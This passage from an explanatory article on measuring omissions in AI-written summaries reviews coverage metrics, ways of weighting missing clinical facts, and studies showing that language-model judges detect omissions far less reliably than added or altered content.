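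Length also affects comparisons between ordinary systems. In RoSE, a system called GSum covered 44.5% of the units in its news summaries and one called GLOBAL covered 36.4%, but GSum's summaries averaged 78 words and GLOBAL's 56. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues therefore also report a version that penalizes any summary longer than its reference:

adjusted coverage = coverage × e^((1 − summary length ÷ reference length) ÷ α)

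The constant α was chosen so that the adjusted score no longer rose or fell with length. This adjustment shrank the gap between the two systems from eight points to less than one (34.9% and 34.1%).

FineSurE instead reports conciseness next to completeness, its name for coverage:

conciseness = summary sentences that contain a key fact ÷ all summary sentences

The copied memo scores 3 ÷ 8 for conciseness, compared with 3 ÷ 4 for summary A, 2 ÷ 4 for summary C and 1 ÷ 4 for summary B. Because the formula counts sentences, a summary that joined all eight facts into one long sentence would score 1 ÷ 1. Conciseness is also harder to judge automatically than completeness. Lee and colleagues found that automatic conciseness scores had a correlation of at most 0.51 with human judgments for any kind of text, compared with 0.68 for completeness. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026)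 still uses both FineSurE scores.

GAMUT's scoring formula has no such limit or penalty. Naming an eighth dish that is not on the list does not change the score, so a longer answer can raise the score but cannot lower it unless it contradicts something.

TREC limits report length in advance. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes a task in which systems write reports with citations, of up to 2,000 characters on some topics and 10,000 on others. Besides coverage, it reports the harmonic mean of coverage and the share of sentences that their citations support. A copied sentence has perfect support, so this combined score would not discourage copying without the character limit. Even with the limit, only 9,485 of the 24,399 report sentences that assessors checked mentioned a nugget. The other 61% could be padding, or they could contain worthwhile facts that were not on the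 list.

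## Who decides which missing facts matter?

Every coverage score depends on a judgement about which facts matter. Whoever lists the key facts makes that judgement, and so does whoever decides to count them all equally. The Pyramid method weights each fact by how many of several writers include it in their summaries, but a different group of writers could produce different weights.

These judgements can be very unstable. To grade the omissions in their benchmark, Fox and colleagues had two frontier models, successive generations of one family, sort the same 171 facts from consultations into critical, supporting and peripheral. The models gave the same grade to 66% of the facts, but graders who use one grade most of the time often agree by chance, and here chance alone would have produced about 59% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two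 graders reach, was 0.177, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The disagreements also leaned one way, with one model grading as critical 37 of the 52 facts that the other graded as supporting.

With a written rubric, two models from different families reached a kappa of 0.662 on 683 facts. The rubric probably explains only part of the improvement, because the first comparison used a different pair of models and different facts. When Fox and colleagues kept the harder design of the first comparison, which matched facts across separately written lists, kappa with the rubric was 0.50 to 0.56, still a large improvement.

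### Do models and people agree on what is important?

A model's judgments of importance can be consistent and still differ from people's. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) inferred what 13 models prioritize from what they kept as the length limit shrank. Each model summarized the same documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, and the researchers checked which questions each summary could still answer, such as who took part in a study. They interpreted the questions that even the shortest summaries answered as the ones the model treats as most important.

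These priorities barely changed when a model repeated the task, but they correlated only weakly with the ratings of 18 experts, at 0.35 for the best model. Asking a model to rate the questions directly worked better, and GPT-4o reached a correlation of 0.53. In one example, three physicians all gave the top rating of 5 to whether a summary of a clinical trial reports its statistical results, while the rating inferred from the models' summaries was 2.5.

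The experts did not always agree with each other either. The average correlation between their ratings was 0.60 for meetings and 0.46 for clinical trials, but only 0.26 for the related-work sections of language-processing papers and 0.16 for the discussion sections of astrophysics papers. The astrophysicists agreed too little for any model to be expected to match them closely, but the models' match with the experts was also weak for meetings and trials. The models date from 2024 or earlier. The experts rated questions without writing summaries themselves, so their ratings may differ from what they would have included.

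Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025), in *MedPAIR*, found a similar gap on 1,300 exam-style questions about patients. Thirty-six physician trainees marked each sentence of a case as highly relevant to the answer, slightly relevant or irrelevant. GPT-4o labelled the sentences the same way, and for three open models a program estimated which sentences had most influenced the answer. Agreement with the trainees ranged from 44.9% to 65.9%, and the models missed more than 30% of the sentences that trainees considered highly relevant. A common mistake was giving weight to extreme but irrelevant laboratory values.

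The trainees are an imperfect standard, since they answered more than half of the questions wrong. But Hao and colleagues discarded the labels that came with wrong answers, and removing the sentences that trainees thought unimportant made both the trainees and most of the models more accurate. The labels therefore seem to reflect, at least partly, which details matter for a diagnosis, though choosing details for one exam question is easier than choosing them for a summary.

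### Why not count every missing fact?

Counting every missing fact equally would avoid the need to decide which ones matter, but it would penalize summaries for being short and still could not distinguish Summary A of the bridge memo from Summary B.

An experiment on text embeddings suggests that this can go badly. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers so that a program can measure how similar two texts are. In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) trained a small embedding model on about 67,000 sets of three texts: an original, a rewrite in another style that kept all the facts, and a near-copy with one fact changed. The training rewarded the model for placing the original closer to the rewrite than to the near-copy, with the goal that two texts would get a high similarity score only when they contained the same facts.

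Adeola then used the model to compare news articles with 1,600 summaries that experts had rated. After the training, the correlation between the similarity score and the experts' ratings of consistency, which is roughly faithfulness, fell from 0.2061 to 0.0198, and the correlation with their ratings of relevance fell from 0.4124 to 0.1204. This is probably because even a very good summary of a news article leaves out most of it, so a model that looks for near-complete retention gives it a poor score.

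Omissions may not explain the whole drop, because the training also made the model worse at telling texts apart in general. For example, the average similarity of sentences that contradict each other rose from 0.30 to 0.80. The original correlation with consistency was also low, so it had little room to fall.

### Weighing a fact by its consequences

Another approach asks what would happen if the reader never learned the fact. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) does this for the part of a clinical note that records the patient's own account. Doctors use this part to work out what might be wrong, so the method weights each missing fact by its effect on the diagnosis. GPT-4 reads the conversation, lists its facts and suggests up to ten possible diagnoses. It then finds the facts that the summary omits and grades them by how much the diagnoses depend on them. A critical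 fact gets a weight of 1, an important one 0.5 and any other 0.1. In one case, the summary of a tired and dizzy patient left out her low haemoglobin (weight 1) and her trip to Vermont (weight 0.1).

This grade can undervalue a fact that is the only clue to an unlikely diagnosis, so each fact also gets a uniqueness weight. GPT-4 groups the facts that support or count against each diagnosis by the underlying mechanism, and each fact in a group gets 1 divided by the size of the group. Pain and swelling in the same place both point to inflammation, so each gets 1 ÷ 2, because a doctor who learns of one can still suspect inflammation. If eating iceberg lettuce is the only evidence for a Listeria infection, it gets 1 ÷ 1. The summary's score adds up the larger weight for each omitted fact:

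omission score = sum, over the omitted facts, of the larger of importance and uniqueness

Three doctors reviewed 330 facts and agreed with GPT-4's importance grades 89.3% of the time. However, their forms were prefilled with GPT-4's grades, which probably raised the figure. On another 51 facts that all three doctors graded, the kappa between pairs of doctors was 0.62 to 0.68.

Adding up the weights can also make several minor omissions count for more than one critical omission. Schumacher and colleagues compare a summary that lacks one critical fact, a patient's swollen ankles, with one that lacks five lesser facts, and conclude that the weights rank the two sensibly. But the weights they print for the five facts are three of 0.5 and two of 0.1, which add up to 1.7. The summary that lacks the critical fact scores only 1, so it is the better summary by the formula.

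A more basic weakness is that the method counts only the consequences the model generates. If Lyme disease is not among GPT-4's diagnoses, the trip to Vermont keeps its weight of 0.1, even though the patient could have caught it there. Facts that don't affect the diagnosis can also matter, such as whether the patient has anyone at home to help.

The method works best when the reader has one clear decision to make, as the operator of the 15-tonne truck does. The weight limit changes that decision. Once the operator knows the limit, the cracked girder makes no further difference, but it matters a great deal to the engineer who plans the repair.

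### Learning from what people have included

Lin and colleagues use clinicians' past choices to judge which facts matter. They trained their detector, OmitEHR, on clinicians' summaries of 5,000 hospital stays, and it ranks every sentence in a new patient's notes by the probability that a clinician would include its content. A language model then checks whether the AI-written summary covers the top 100 sentences, and any it does not cover become candidate omissions.

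In a blinded review of 25 hospital stays, the two clinicians compared OmitEHR with a similar pipeline in which a language model, GPT-5-mini, rated the importance of every sentence.

| Result | OmitEHR | Pipeline with a language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions per summary confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Omissions per summary confirmed by both clinicians | 2.84 | 0.68 |
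| Summaries with an omission that both confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| Agreement between the clinicians (kappa) | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Past choices were a better guide than the judge's ratings in this review. The two pipelines did about equally well on their top candidate, so the advantage came from candidates further down the list. The result is also less certain because, on 300 sentences that clinicians had labelled by hand, OmitEHR was no better than the judge at predicting which ones the original summary reflected. Its AUROC was 0.820 and the judge's was 0.857, a difference that could easily be chance.

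When the clinicians reviewed candidate omissions, they most often rejected one because the missing fact was not important enough, and they often disagreed about which facts were.

Past summaries show what clinicians included, which is not always what they should have included. Under the instructions for labelling the training data, a sentence can be "clinically true and important yet be 0", where 0 means that the clinician's summary does not reflect it. Facts that clinicians habitually leave out therefore rank low and never reach the top 100, so the detector will not report them when an AI summary leaves them out too.

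*A Closed-Loop Audit of Electronic Discharge Summary Completeness and Safety Netting* checked 100 surgical discharge summaries from a military hospital in Jordan for 12 items. None of the 100 listed warning signs that should send the patient back to a doctor, and none mentioned pending tissue results. Some of these patients may have had no results pending, but all needed to know when to seek help. A detector trained only on these summaries would have no examples showing that either item is worth including.

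Leaving pending test results out of a summary is usually harmless but occasionally dangerous. *Discharging Patients With Pending Microbiology Cultures*, a review, cites a study in which 41% of patients left hospital with at least one test result outstanding. Only 9.4% of those results needed action, but more than 60% of the discharging physicians did not know about them. A model that learns from frequency would learn that pending results rarely belong in a summary, and it could miss the few that do.

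Neither of these studies involved OmitEHR, and the hospital that supplied its training data may have better habits. OmitEHR also checks only the narrative of the hospital stay, and advice for the patient often goes in another part of the discharge summary. But the clinicians' review could not have exposed the problem, because the clinicians saw only candidates that the model had ranked highly. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the review does not measure how many omissions the detector misses. A hospital could reduce the risk by always checking for a short list of required items, however low the model ranks them.

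### Following a rubric or the reader's own question

The remaining option is to write down what counts as important. Under the rubric that Fox and colleagues used, a fact is critical if an error involving it would plausibly lead a competent doctor, or the next clinician to read the note, to do something different, or if the error removes a safeguard such as an allergy warning. A fact is supporting if the error only weakens the note as a record, and peripheral otherwise. A grader who cannot decide between two grades chooses the lower one.

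People seem able to apply this rubric consistently. Two clinicians, one of them an author of the study, graded 32 errors from the scribe audit between them. They matched the existing grades on 25 and were one grade off on the other seven.

Grades can be consistent and still be too high or too low. One family of models graded 64% of 472 facts as critical with the rubric and 51% without it, and the study does not show which figure is closer to the truth. The rubric explicitly does not settle which facts are clinically important in general.

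The rubric makes grades more consistent partly because it is written for one kind of reader, another clinician. Summaries written for patients, or of other kinds of documents, would need different rubrics. Bedi and colleagues rewrite their definitions of essential and relevant content for each document type. For biomedical articles, they count the main result as essential but detailed figures as not relevant, although a physician choosing a treatment may want those figures.

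The reader's own question is a more specific guide to which missing facts matter, but it is hard to turn into a score. Cachola and colleagues asked 20 people, including researchers, nurses and students, to enter questions from their own work and describe their background. For each question, participants compared four AI summaries of relevant papers, two at a time, and picked the one that better met their needs. The team then checked how often automatic measures gave the same summary the higher score.

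One measure was designed to score a summary by what its reader needs. A language model listed what a reader with a given background and question would need to know, and the score was the share of those needs that the summary met. Its agreement with the readers was −0.150 with one judge model and −0.087 with another, where 0 is chance. The other measures did not do much better, with the best reaching 0.173.

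Cachola and colleagues suggest two reasons. The needs a model infers may differ from the reader's own, and the score weights all needs equally. The judges were also weak by current standards, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, and readers may have chosen partly by style. A better judge with the same information might therefore do well.

Even a clear question can leave out what the reader wants. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) quotes a doctor's comment on a summary of medical research: "I was looking for an APPROACH and not therapy". A summary could contain every key fact about therapy and still fail that reader.

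### Is a universal standard possible?

Peyrard (2018), in *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization*, offers a single formula for everyone, but makes the reader one of its inputs:

importance of a fact = (prominence in the source)^α ÷ (reader's prior knowledge of it)^β, scaled so that all the facts add up to 1

The constants α and β set how much prominence and prior knowledge count. If both are 1 and two facts are equally prominent, but the reader knows one four times as well, the less familiar fact gets four times the weight. An operator who has often driven past the bridge knows it is open to cars, so a summary should focus on the weight limit.

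But the operator knows no more about the handrail's paint than about the weight limit, so the formula gives both facts the same weight. Peyrard allows for this by setting prior knowledge artificially low for facts that interest the reader, which gives those facts more weight. The formula therefore doesn't settle which facts matter, because someone must still decide what interests the reader.

The formula suggests that people will disagree more when the facts have nearly equal weights, because many different summaries are then equally good and two sensible people can easily choose different ones. When a few facts have most of the weight, only a few summaries are good. This may be why the experts agreed fairly well about meetings but hardly at all about astrophysics papers, though nobody has tested that explanation.

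Researchers also disagree about what to do with such differences. Cachola and colleagues expect readers with different backgrounds to want different things, and say that agreement between them would suggest the study had failed to capture their needs. Fox and colleagues treat disagreement as a problem for a rubric to reduce. These positions are compatible, because Cachola's readers had their own questions, while Fox's graders all judged on behalf of the same imagined clinician. However, fixing the reader does not remove all disagreement. Lin and colleagues' two clinicians judged the same candidates for the same purpose, and their kappa was at most 0.43.

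No single list of key facts suits every reader. Even a drug allergy, which almost any clinician would want to know about, is not something the clerk who prepares the patient's bill needs to know. A coverage score therefore means little unless the reader is specified. Summary A of the bridge memo scores 3 ÷ 3 for the truck operator but 0 ÷ 1 for the handrail crew, who need only the fact about the paint.

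## Can a language-model judge notice what is missing?

Evaluators can ask a language-model judge whether a summary omits anything important, even without a list of key facts. Fox and colleagues tested how much this helps on OmissionBench, their set of clinical notes that each contain one planted error.

### Eight ways to set up a judge

The experiment tested combinations of three choices. The judge checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether the note left out anything important. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. It answered once, or eight times with the answers averaged in a way that limits the effect of extreme ones. One GPT model did all the judging, without reasoning before it answered, because Fox and colleagues wanted to match the cost and speed limits of real evaluations.

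Their main measure, paired discrimination, is how often the judge scores a flawed note below the sound version of the same note, with ties counted as half. A judge that always scores the sound version higher gets 1, and one that cannot tell the two apart gets 0.5. The table also shows how often each design flagged a note with an omission and how often it wrongly flagged a sound one (its false-alarm rate).

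| What the judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired, added or altered content | Paired, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Sound notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
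| Faithfulness and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Faithfulness and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Faithfulness and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Faithfulness and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Paired discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The low figures for omissions come mostly from ties. When the judge scored faithfulness and completeness once, it gave the note with the omission a lower score in 27% of pairs, the same score in 63% and a higher score in 10%. In the bridge example, this judge would usually give Summary A the same score with and without the weight limit.

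The best design, in the last row, did somewhat better on the omissions that matter most. Its paired discrimination was 0.683 when the missing fact was critical and 0.568 when it was peripheral. It was 0.690 when every trace of the fact was gone and 0.526 when the note still stated the fact elsewhere. Including that last group slightly understates the judges' ability, because someone who reads the whole note can still find the fact. But even 0.690 is far below the same design's 0.939 on added or altered content.

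The notes with added or altered content came from an earlier version of the benchmark, so they might have been easier. Fox and colleagues checked this by running the best design on 300 texts from MEDEC, a collection in which physicians labelled clinical errors, none of them omissions. Paired discrimination was 0.827, so the judge can also find wrong statements that other people planted. G-Eval was also weaker on omissions in OmissionBench, scoring 0.568 on them and 0.890 on added or altered content.

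### Why paired scores overstate what a deployed judge can do

In real use, the judge has no complete version of the summary for comparison, so it scores one summary by itself, and someone must decide beforehand which scores count as a warning. Suppose a judge gives Summary A 8 out of 10, and 7 after the weight limit is removed. It has ranked the two versions correctly, but if it also gives 7 to a good summary of another memo, no threshold will flag the incomplete summary without also flagging the good one. Scores vary between texts for many reasons, and one missing fact changes a score very little.

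None of the eight designs was usable on single notes. The four that gave scores flagged few notes of any kind, and the best flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the sound ones. The yes/no designs that asked about completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the sound ones. Chance could explain even that gap if the three repeat runs are counted as one, and few hospitals would accept a checker that flags nearly a third of their good notes.

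A different threshold would not have helped. AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, ranged from 0.503 to 0.575 across the eight designs. It is the probability that a detector ranks a random flawed item as more suspect than a random sound one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

Suppose a hospital runs the best design on 1,000 notes, and 154 of them have an important omission, the rate the scribe audit found. At the rates above, the judge would flag about 13 of the 154 and about 55 of the other 846. A clinician who reread the flagged notes would find an important omission in about 19% of them, compared with 15% of notes picked at random.

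### Remedies that did not work

The three choices in the experiment are the most obvious ways to improve a judge. Each made the judge only slightly better at picking out the incomplete notes, and together they raised paired discrimination on omissions from 0.500 to 0.634.

Asking the judge to check completeness raised paired discrimination by 0.04 to 0.08, but it mostly made the judge more likely to flag any note. Fox and colleagues tested this on MEDEC, whose texts have no omissions to find. Adding the request raised the share of flawed texts flagged from 87.8% to 96.8%, and the share of error-free texts flagged from 52.8% to 72.9%. The judge's AUROC barely changed.

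When asked for a score instead of a yes or no, the judge flagged fewer notes of both kinds. Asking eight times mainly broke ties. For the judge that scored faithfulness and completeness, it raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 27% to 43%, but it also raised the share ranked incorrectly from 10% to 16%.

New wording did slightly better. The company where the researchers work uses a faithfulness judge whose prompt says that "omissions are NOT errors". They compared the original prompt with a version that lacks this line and a version that tells the judge to report omissions:

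| Wording | Paired, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Sound notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, omissions are not errors | 0.518 | 16.4% | 12.1% |
| Line deleted | 0.505 | 13.1% | 12.1% |
| Instruction to report omissions | 0.556 | 25.6% | 12.1% |

Deleting the line that excused omissions did not help, so that line was not the only reason the judge missed them. Telling the judge to report omissions nearly doubled the share it flagged without adding false alarms. No other change of wording, scope or format did this. Even with the instruction, the judge passed three quarters of the incomplete notes and wrongly flagged one in eight sound notes.

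The researchers also searched automatically for a better prompt using GEPA, a tool that runs a prompt on examples, has a language model rewrite it based on descriptions of its mistakes, and keeps the versions that score higher. The first search produced a prompt that wrongly flagged 2 of 22 sound notes (9.1%) during development. On notes from outside the search, it wrongly flagged 21.9% of the sound ones and caught only 23.0% of those with omissions. In a later, more careful search, the winning prompt passed a test on 20 consultations but improved paired discrimination by only 0.004 on 47 others that the researchers had held back.

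These searches may have been too restricted to find a good prompt. The prompt that won the first search told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and check each one against the note, but the judge had no room to reason before answering, so it could hardly follow the instruction. Methods that let the judge reason first are among those that work better.

### A second model family

To see whether the weakness was specific to GPT models, Fox and colleagues ran two of the eight designs on a Gemini model with identical prompts. Paired discrimination was 0.951 and 0.961 on added or altered content, and 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions. The gap was about as large as with the GPT models.

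The one difference was that Gemini, when it scored faithfulness and completeness, flagged 19.1% to 20.5% of the notes with omissions in each of three runs and only 0.9% to 3.6% of the sound ones. It missed about four omissions in five, but a user would have good reason to take its flags seriously. The difference may come from reasoning rather than the model family, because Gemini's service does not let users turn reasoning off, while the GPT judge ran without it. The finding that no design is usable on single notes therefore applies to one GPT model that answers without reasoning, but the gap between omissions and other errors appears to be more general.

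### Why is a missing fact harder to notice?

One explanation for missed omissions is that they leave nothing in the summary for the judge to check. The judge can compare a wrong weight limit with the memo, but if the summary leaves the limit out, no sentence prompts the judge to look for it.

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested this outside medicine in *AbsenceBench*. They showed a model a document and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, and asked it to list the missing lines, a task that a short ordinary program could do perfectly. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and code changes from GitHub, a code-sharing site. The score, F1, combines precision and recall as F1@K does, on a scale from 0 to 100.

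Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning was the best of 14 models at finding deletions, scoring 87.3 on poems, 95.4 on numbers and 30.9 on code changes, an average of 71.2. GPT-4.1 averaged 49.3. Three of the models also took a reversed test, in which they had to find lines from the Harry Potter books inserted into poems and code changes. They scored almost perfectly on the poems and at least 86.2 on the code. On deletions, the same three models scored between 30.2 and 73.5 on the poems and between 29.0 and 35.7 on the code.

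Part of this difference comes from the choice of inserted lines. A line about Harry Potter stands out in a poem or a computer program even to a reader who never sees the original, but a reader can find a deletion only by comparing the two versions. A fairer test would insert lines that could belong in the text.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in how language models process text. Almost all of them are Transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to draw on information from other positions in the text as they process each word. A deleted line leaves no position to draw on. To test this explanation, the researchers marked each gap with either the words "missing line" or a row of underscores. The markers raised scores by an average of 35.7% relative to scores without them. With the "missing line" marker, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 66.9 to 83.3.

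This result fits the explanation but does not prove it. A marker also shows the model how many gaps there are and where, which is a large part of the answer. The model then only has to find the same place in the original and copy the missing line. Any reader would do better with that help, whatever caused the mistakes.

Newer results suggest that the attention mechanism does not prevent models from finding gaps, at least in simple texts. In *Croissant Tasks*, Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rebuild published benchmarks from structured descriptions. On the rebuilt AbsenceBench tests, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on number sequences, but only 23.4 or 44.7 on code changes, depending on the version of the test program. The model came out in 2025, only a few months after the best models in the original study. The benchmark's leaderboard, on the page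 *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still lists only the original models, so it does not show how the models of late 2026 would do.

High scores on AbsenceBench would not show that a model can judge summaries. In the benchmark, every missing line is an error. Summaries leave out most of the source on purpose and reword the rest, so a judge has to find what is missing and decide which omissions matter. Fu and colleagues warn that a model could solve their benchmark and still handle omissions badly elsewhere.

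### Omissions as errors without a witness

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, give a more precise explanation that doesn't depend on how language models work. Suppose a reviewer has a list of answers and can ask a perfect oracle whether any given item is correct. The reviewer can find wrong items by asking about everything on the list, but must think of a missing item before asking about it. Even with perfect judgments of single items, the reviewer can therefore overlook an omission, and can't be sure the list is complete without checking every possible item or knowing how many there should be. Chen and colleagues call omissions "witness-poor" because nothing on the page reveals them. It also follows that deleting the mistakes in a text can't make it more complete, even though it makes the text more accurate.

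To measure the difference, the researchers gave models 240 lists of words that share a meaning, taken from WordNet, a large database of English words. Some lists were correct, some had two wrong words added, and some had two correct words removed. The models had to say which words to remove and which to add.

| Reviewer | Planted additions caught | Planted omissions caught | Unneeded words added per correct list |
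|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.46 |

The two smaller models caught additions about six or seven times as often as omissions. For the largest model the ratio was only 2.3, but this was because it suggested many more words, some of which were bound to be right. More than five of its suggestions per list were not needed.

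GPT-5.1 seemed to do much better. On the same kind of lists, it caught 85.8% of the additions and 56.9% of the omissions, a ratio of 1.5. But it also suggested removals for 65.4% of the correct lists and additions for 84.2% of them. Chen and colleagues subtracted these false-alarm rates from the detection rates, which left +0.20 for additions and −0.27 for omissions. GPT-5.1 was therefore more likely to suggest adding something to a complete list than to find a word that was missing.

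The negative figure probably makes the model look worse than it is, because WordNet lacks some synonyms and a sensible suggestion can count as a false alarm. The researchers repeated the test with lists that have only one right answer. The model saw 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and reviewed a list meant to contain exactly the words that fit. GPT-5.1 caught 94.3% of the additions and 63.6% of the omissions. After subtraction, the score was +0.30 for additions and +0.09 for omissions, and the margin of error for omissions includes zero.

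This second test is the better evidence that omissions are hard to find, but it also shows that the witness argument does not fully explain why. The model was given all 15 words, so it did not have to come up with any itself. It could have applied the rule to each word, but apparently did not do so reliably.

A language-model judge could find what Summary B leaves out by checking it against each of the eight facts in the memo. If the judge checked only the claims in the summary, it would never notice that the girder, the second fact in the memo, is missing. Finding omissions is harder with a long source, because most of what the summary leaves out will have been left out for good reason.

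### Why two other studies seem to disagree

Two further studies asked language models directly about completeness and got nearly opposite results. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that judges could hardly tell complete medical answers from incomplete ones. Dejl and colleagues found that asking a model in a single prompt which facts were missing worked better on average than their more elaborate methods.

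DeLucia and colleagues tested whether language-model judges could detect incomplete chatbot answers to patients' questions. In one dataset, clinicians had marked what each of 540 answers omitted and how much harm that could do. In the other, with 1,281 answers, clinicians had written a list of criteria for each question, and an answer counted as incomplete if it met fewer than three quarters of them. The study tried three models as judges, including GPT-5 mini, with several kinds of instructions. Excluding one setup with circular labels, AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to review 90% to 92% of all answers.

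As with the clinical notes, giving these judges worked examples and an instruction to look for gaps made them call more answers incomplete, but AUROC stayed about the same.

The judges' reasons also often differed from the clinicians'. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they pointed to the same omission in only 24.6% of cases. Their reasons partly overlapped in 45.2% and were entirely different in 30.2%. These percentages are approximate because GPT-5 mini sorted the reasons into groups. In an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician noted a missing warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the judge wanted signs that the patient should stop exercising and a list of high-risk conditions. Revising the answer on the judge's advice would have left out the clinician's warning.

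Dejl and colleagues gave a model a question, several source texts and an answer, and asked it to list the relevant facts the answer covered and those it left out. They tested this on two datasets in which the source texts contradict one another and each answer reflects only some of them. Scores from the best model, a version of Llama 4, matched the known labels 85% of the time. When the researchers checked 50 outputs by hand, this direct prompt had got 88% of them entirely right, compared with 66% for a method based on questions and 48% for one that compared single statements.

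| Study | What the judge sees | What is missing | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | A transcript and a note | One fact among dozens | The researchers deleted the fact |
| DeLucia and colleagues | A question and an answer, with no source | Anything a patient needs to be safe | Clinicians' judgements |
| Dejl and colleagues | A question, source texts and an answer | Often one whole side of a contradiction | The researchers know which texts the answer reflects |

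The tasks differ enough to explain most of the conflict. Suppose one document gives 1974 as the year a bridge opened, another gives 1976, and an answer to "When did the bridge open?" mentions only 1974. The question makes clear which fact matters, the sources supply the missing date, and the contradiction makes it hard to overlook. In the medical answers there was no source, so the judge had to come up with the missing advice itself, as in the witness argument. Its assessment of what was essential also had to match the clinicians'. When a judge called an answer incomplete and the clinicians did not, it had usually flagged a gap they considered unimportant.

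The clinical notes are an intermediate case. The transcript contains the missing fact, but it also contains many facts that the note can properly leave out, and the note itself contains dozens of others. The size of the omission probably matters too. In AbsenceBench, models generally did better when a larger share of the lines was missing, and most of the contradictory answers lacked a large part of what they should have said.

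Dejl and colleagues' prompt also makes the model write out the covered and missing facts, while most of the judges of clinical notes gave only a verdict or a score. But this difference does not seem to be enough to explain the better results. The strongest single prompt that Fox and colleagues wrote by hand also asked the judge to list critical omissions, and it included eight worked examples. When they counted any note with an entry on that list as flagged, the judge caught only 9.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the sound ones.

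Nobody has run the same prompt on both kinds of material, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the texts and how much from the models or the instructions. The direct prompt had trouble with the longer source texts in one of Dejl and colleagues' datasets, where it sometimes failed to recognize a fact that the answer had reworded. A consultation transcript is also long, and a good note rewords nearly all of it.

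## What makes omissions easier to detect?

Asking a judge about a particular fact, such as whether the summary mentions a cracked girder, specifies what to look for, unlike asking whether anything is missing. Fox and colleagues tested this fact-by-fact approach on OmissionBench.

### Listing the facts before reading the note

Their pipeline has four steps, each a separate call to a language model:

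1. **Extraction.** A model reads only the transcript and writes a numbered list of clinically important facts, each with its evidence. Because it never sees the note, the note cannot influence which facts make the list.
2. **Audit.** Another model removes duplicates, facts that the transcript does not support and items that nobody would expect in a note. It grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. This step shortened the average list from 39.2 facts to 37.6.
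3. **Check.** A model reads the note and the list, and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent. It does not see the grades, which might make it look harder for some facts than for others.
4. **Second look.** The audit model searches the note again for the absent facts. It can overturn a verdict only by quoting the passage that contains the fact. It overturned 26% of them, but this made no measurable difference to the results for whole notes.

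A cheaper two-stage version only extracts the facts and checks whether each one appears in the summary. MED-OMIT had already used lists of facts to score omissions, but Fox and colleagues compared the approach directly with ordinary judges.

The test used 131 omission pairs from 47 consultations that had been kept out of every prompt search. The two-stage pipeline averaged a paired discrimination of 0.786 over three runs (range 0.771 to 0.801), while the best ordinary judge ranged from 0.531 to 0.649 on the same pairs. The full pipeline averaged 0.762, slightly less than the cheaper two-stage version, but only the full pipeline grades severity.

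### Which part of the method helps?

The pipeline differs from an ordinary judge in several ways at once, so Fox and colleagues changed them separately. They started with a judge that gives each note a single score for faithfulness and completeness. They then gave it the pipeline's fact list, room to reason before answering, or both:

| Set-up | Paired discrimination on omissions |
|---|---|
| One score for the whole note | 0.570 |
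| One score, with the fact list | 0.634 |
| One score, with reasoning | 0.670 |
| One score, with the fact list and reasoning | 0.699 |
| A verdict on each fact, without reasoning (two-stage pipeline) | 0.786 |

The list alone accounts for about a third of the gap between the plain judge and the pipeline, and the separate verdicts for the rest. The split is approximate, because the two set-ups that combine the list with a single score each ran only once, and the plain judge's three runs ranged from 0.508 to 0.603.

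A single score loses much of the detail in the list. Even with the list, the judge used only four different scores across all 198 notes, so a complete note often tied with a note missing one fact. Judging each fact separately avoids this loss of detail.

Reasoning helps, but it does not explain the pipeline's advantage. The two-stage check used no reasoning, and adding it in an earlier test on 38 pairs made no improvement (0.813 with reasoning and 0.828 without). How much reasoning helped ordinary judges also depended on the prompt. With the strongest hand-written prompt, it raised the score only from 0.635 to 0.649.

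The list does not need to be very refined. Fox and colleagues also wrote a deliberately simple checker in the style of RAGAS, a popular open-source evaluation library. It extracted about 62 facts per consultation, with no audit, and checked each one. Its coverage score reached 0.801 on the same pairs, about the same as the pipeline with its 39 facts. But under its usual rule of flagging any note that lacks a listed fact, it flagged 98.7% of the sound notes. Even with a good list, someone still has to decide which missing facts justify a warning.

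### Turning verdicts into a warning

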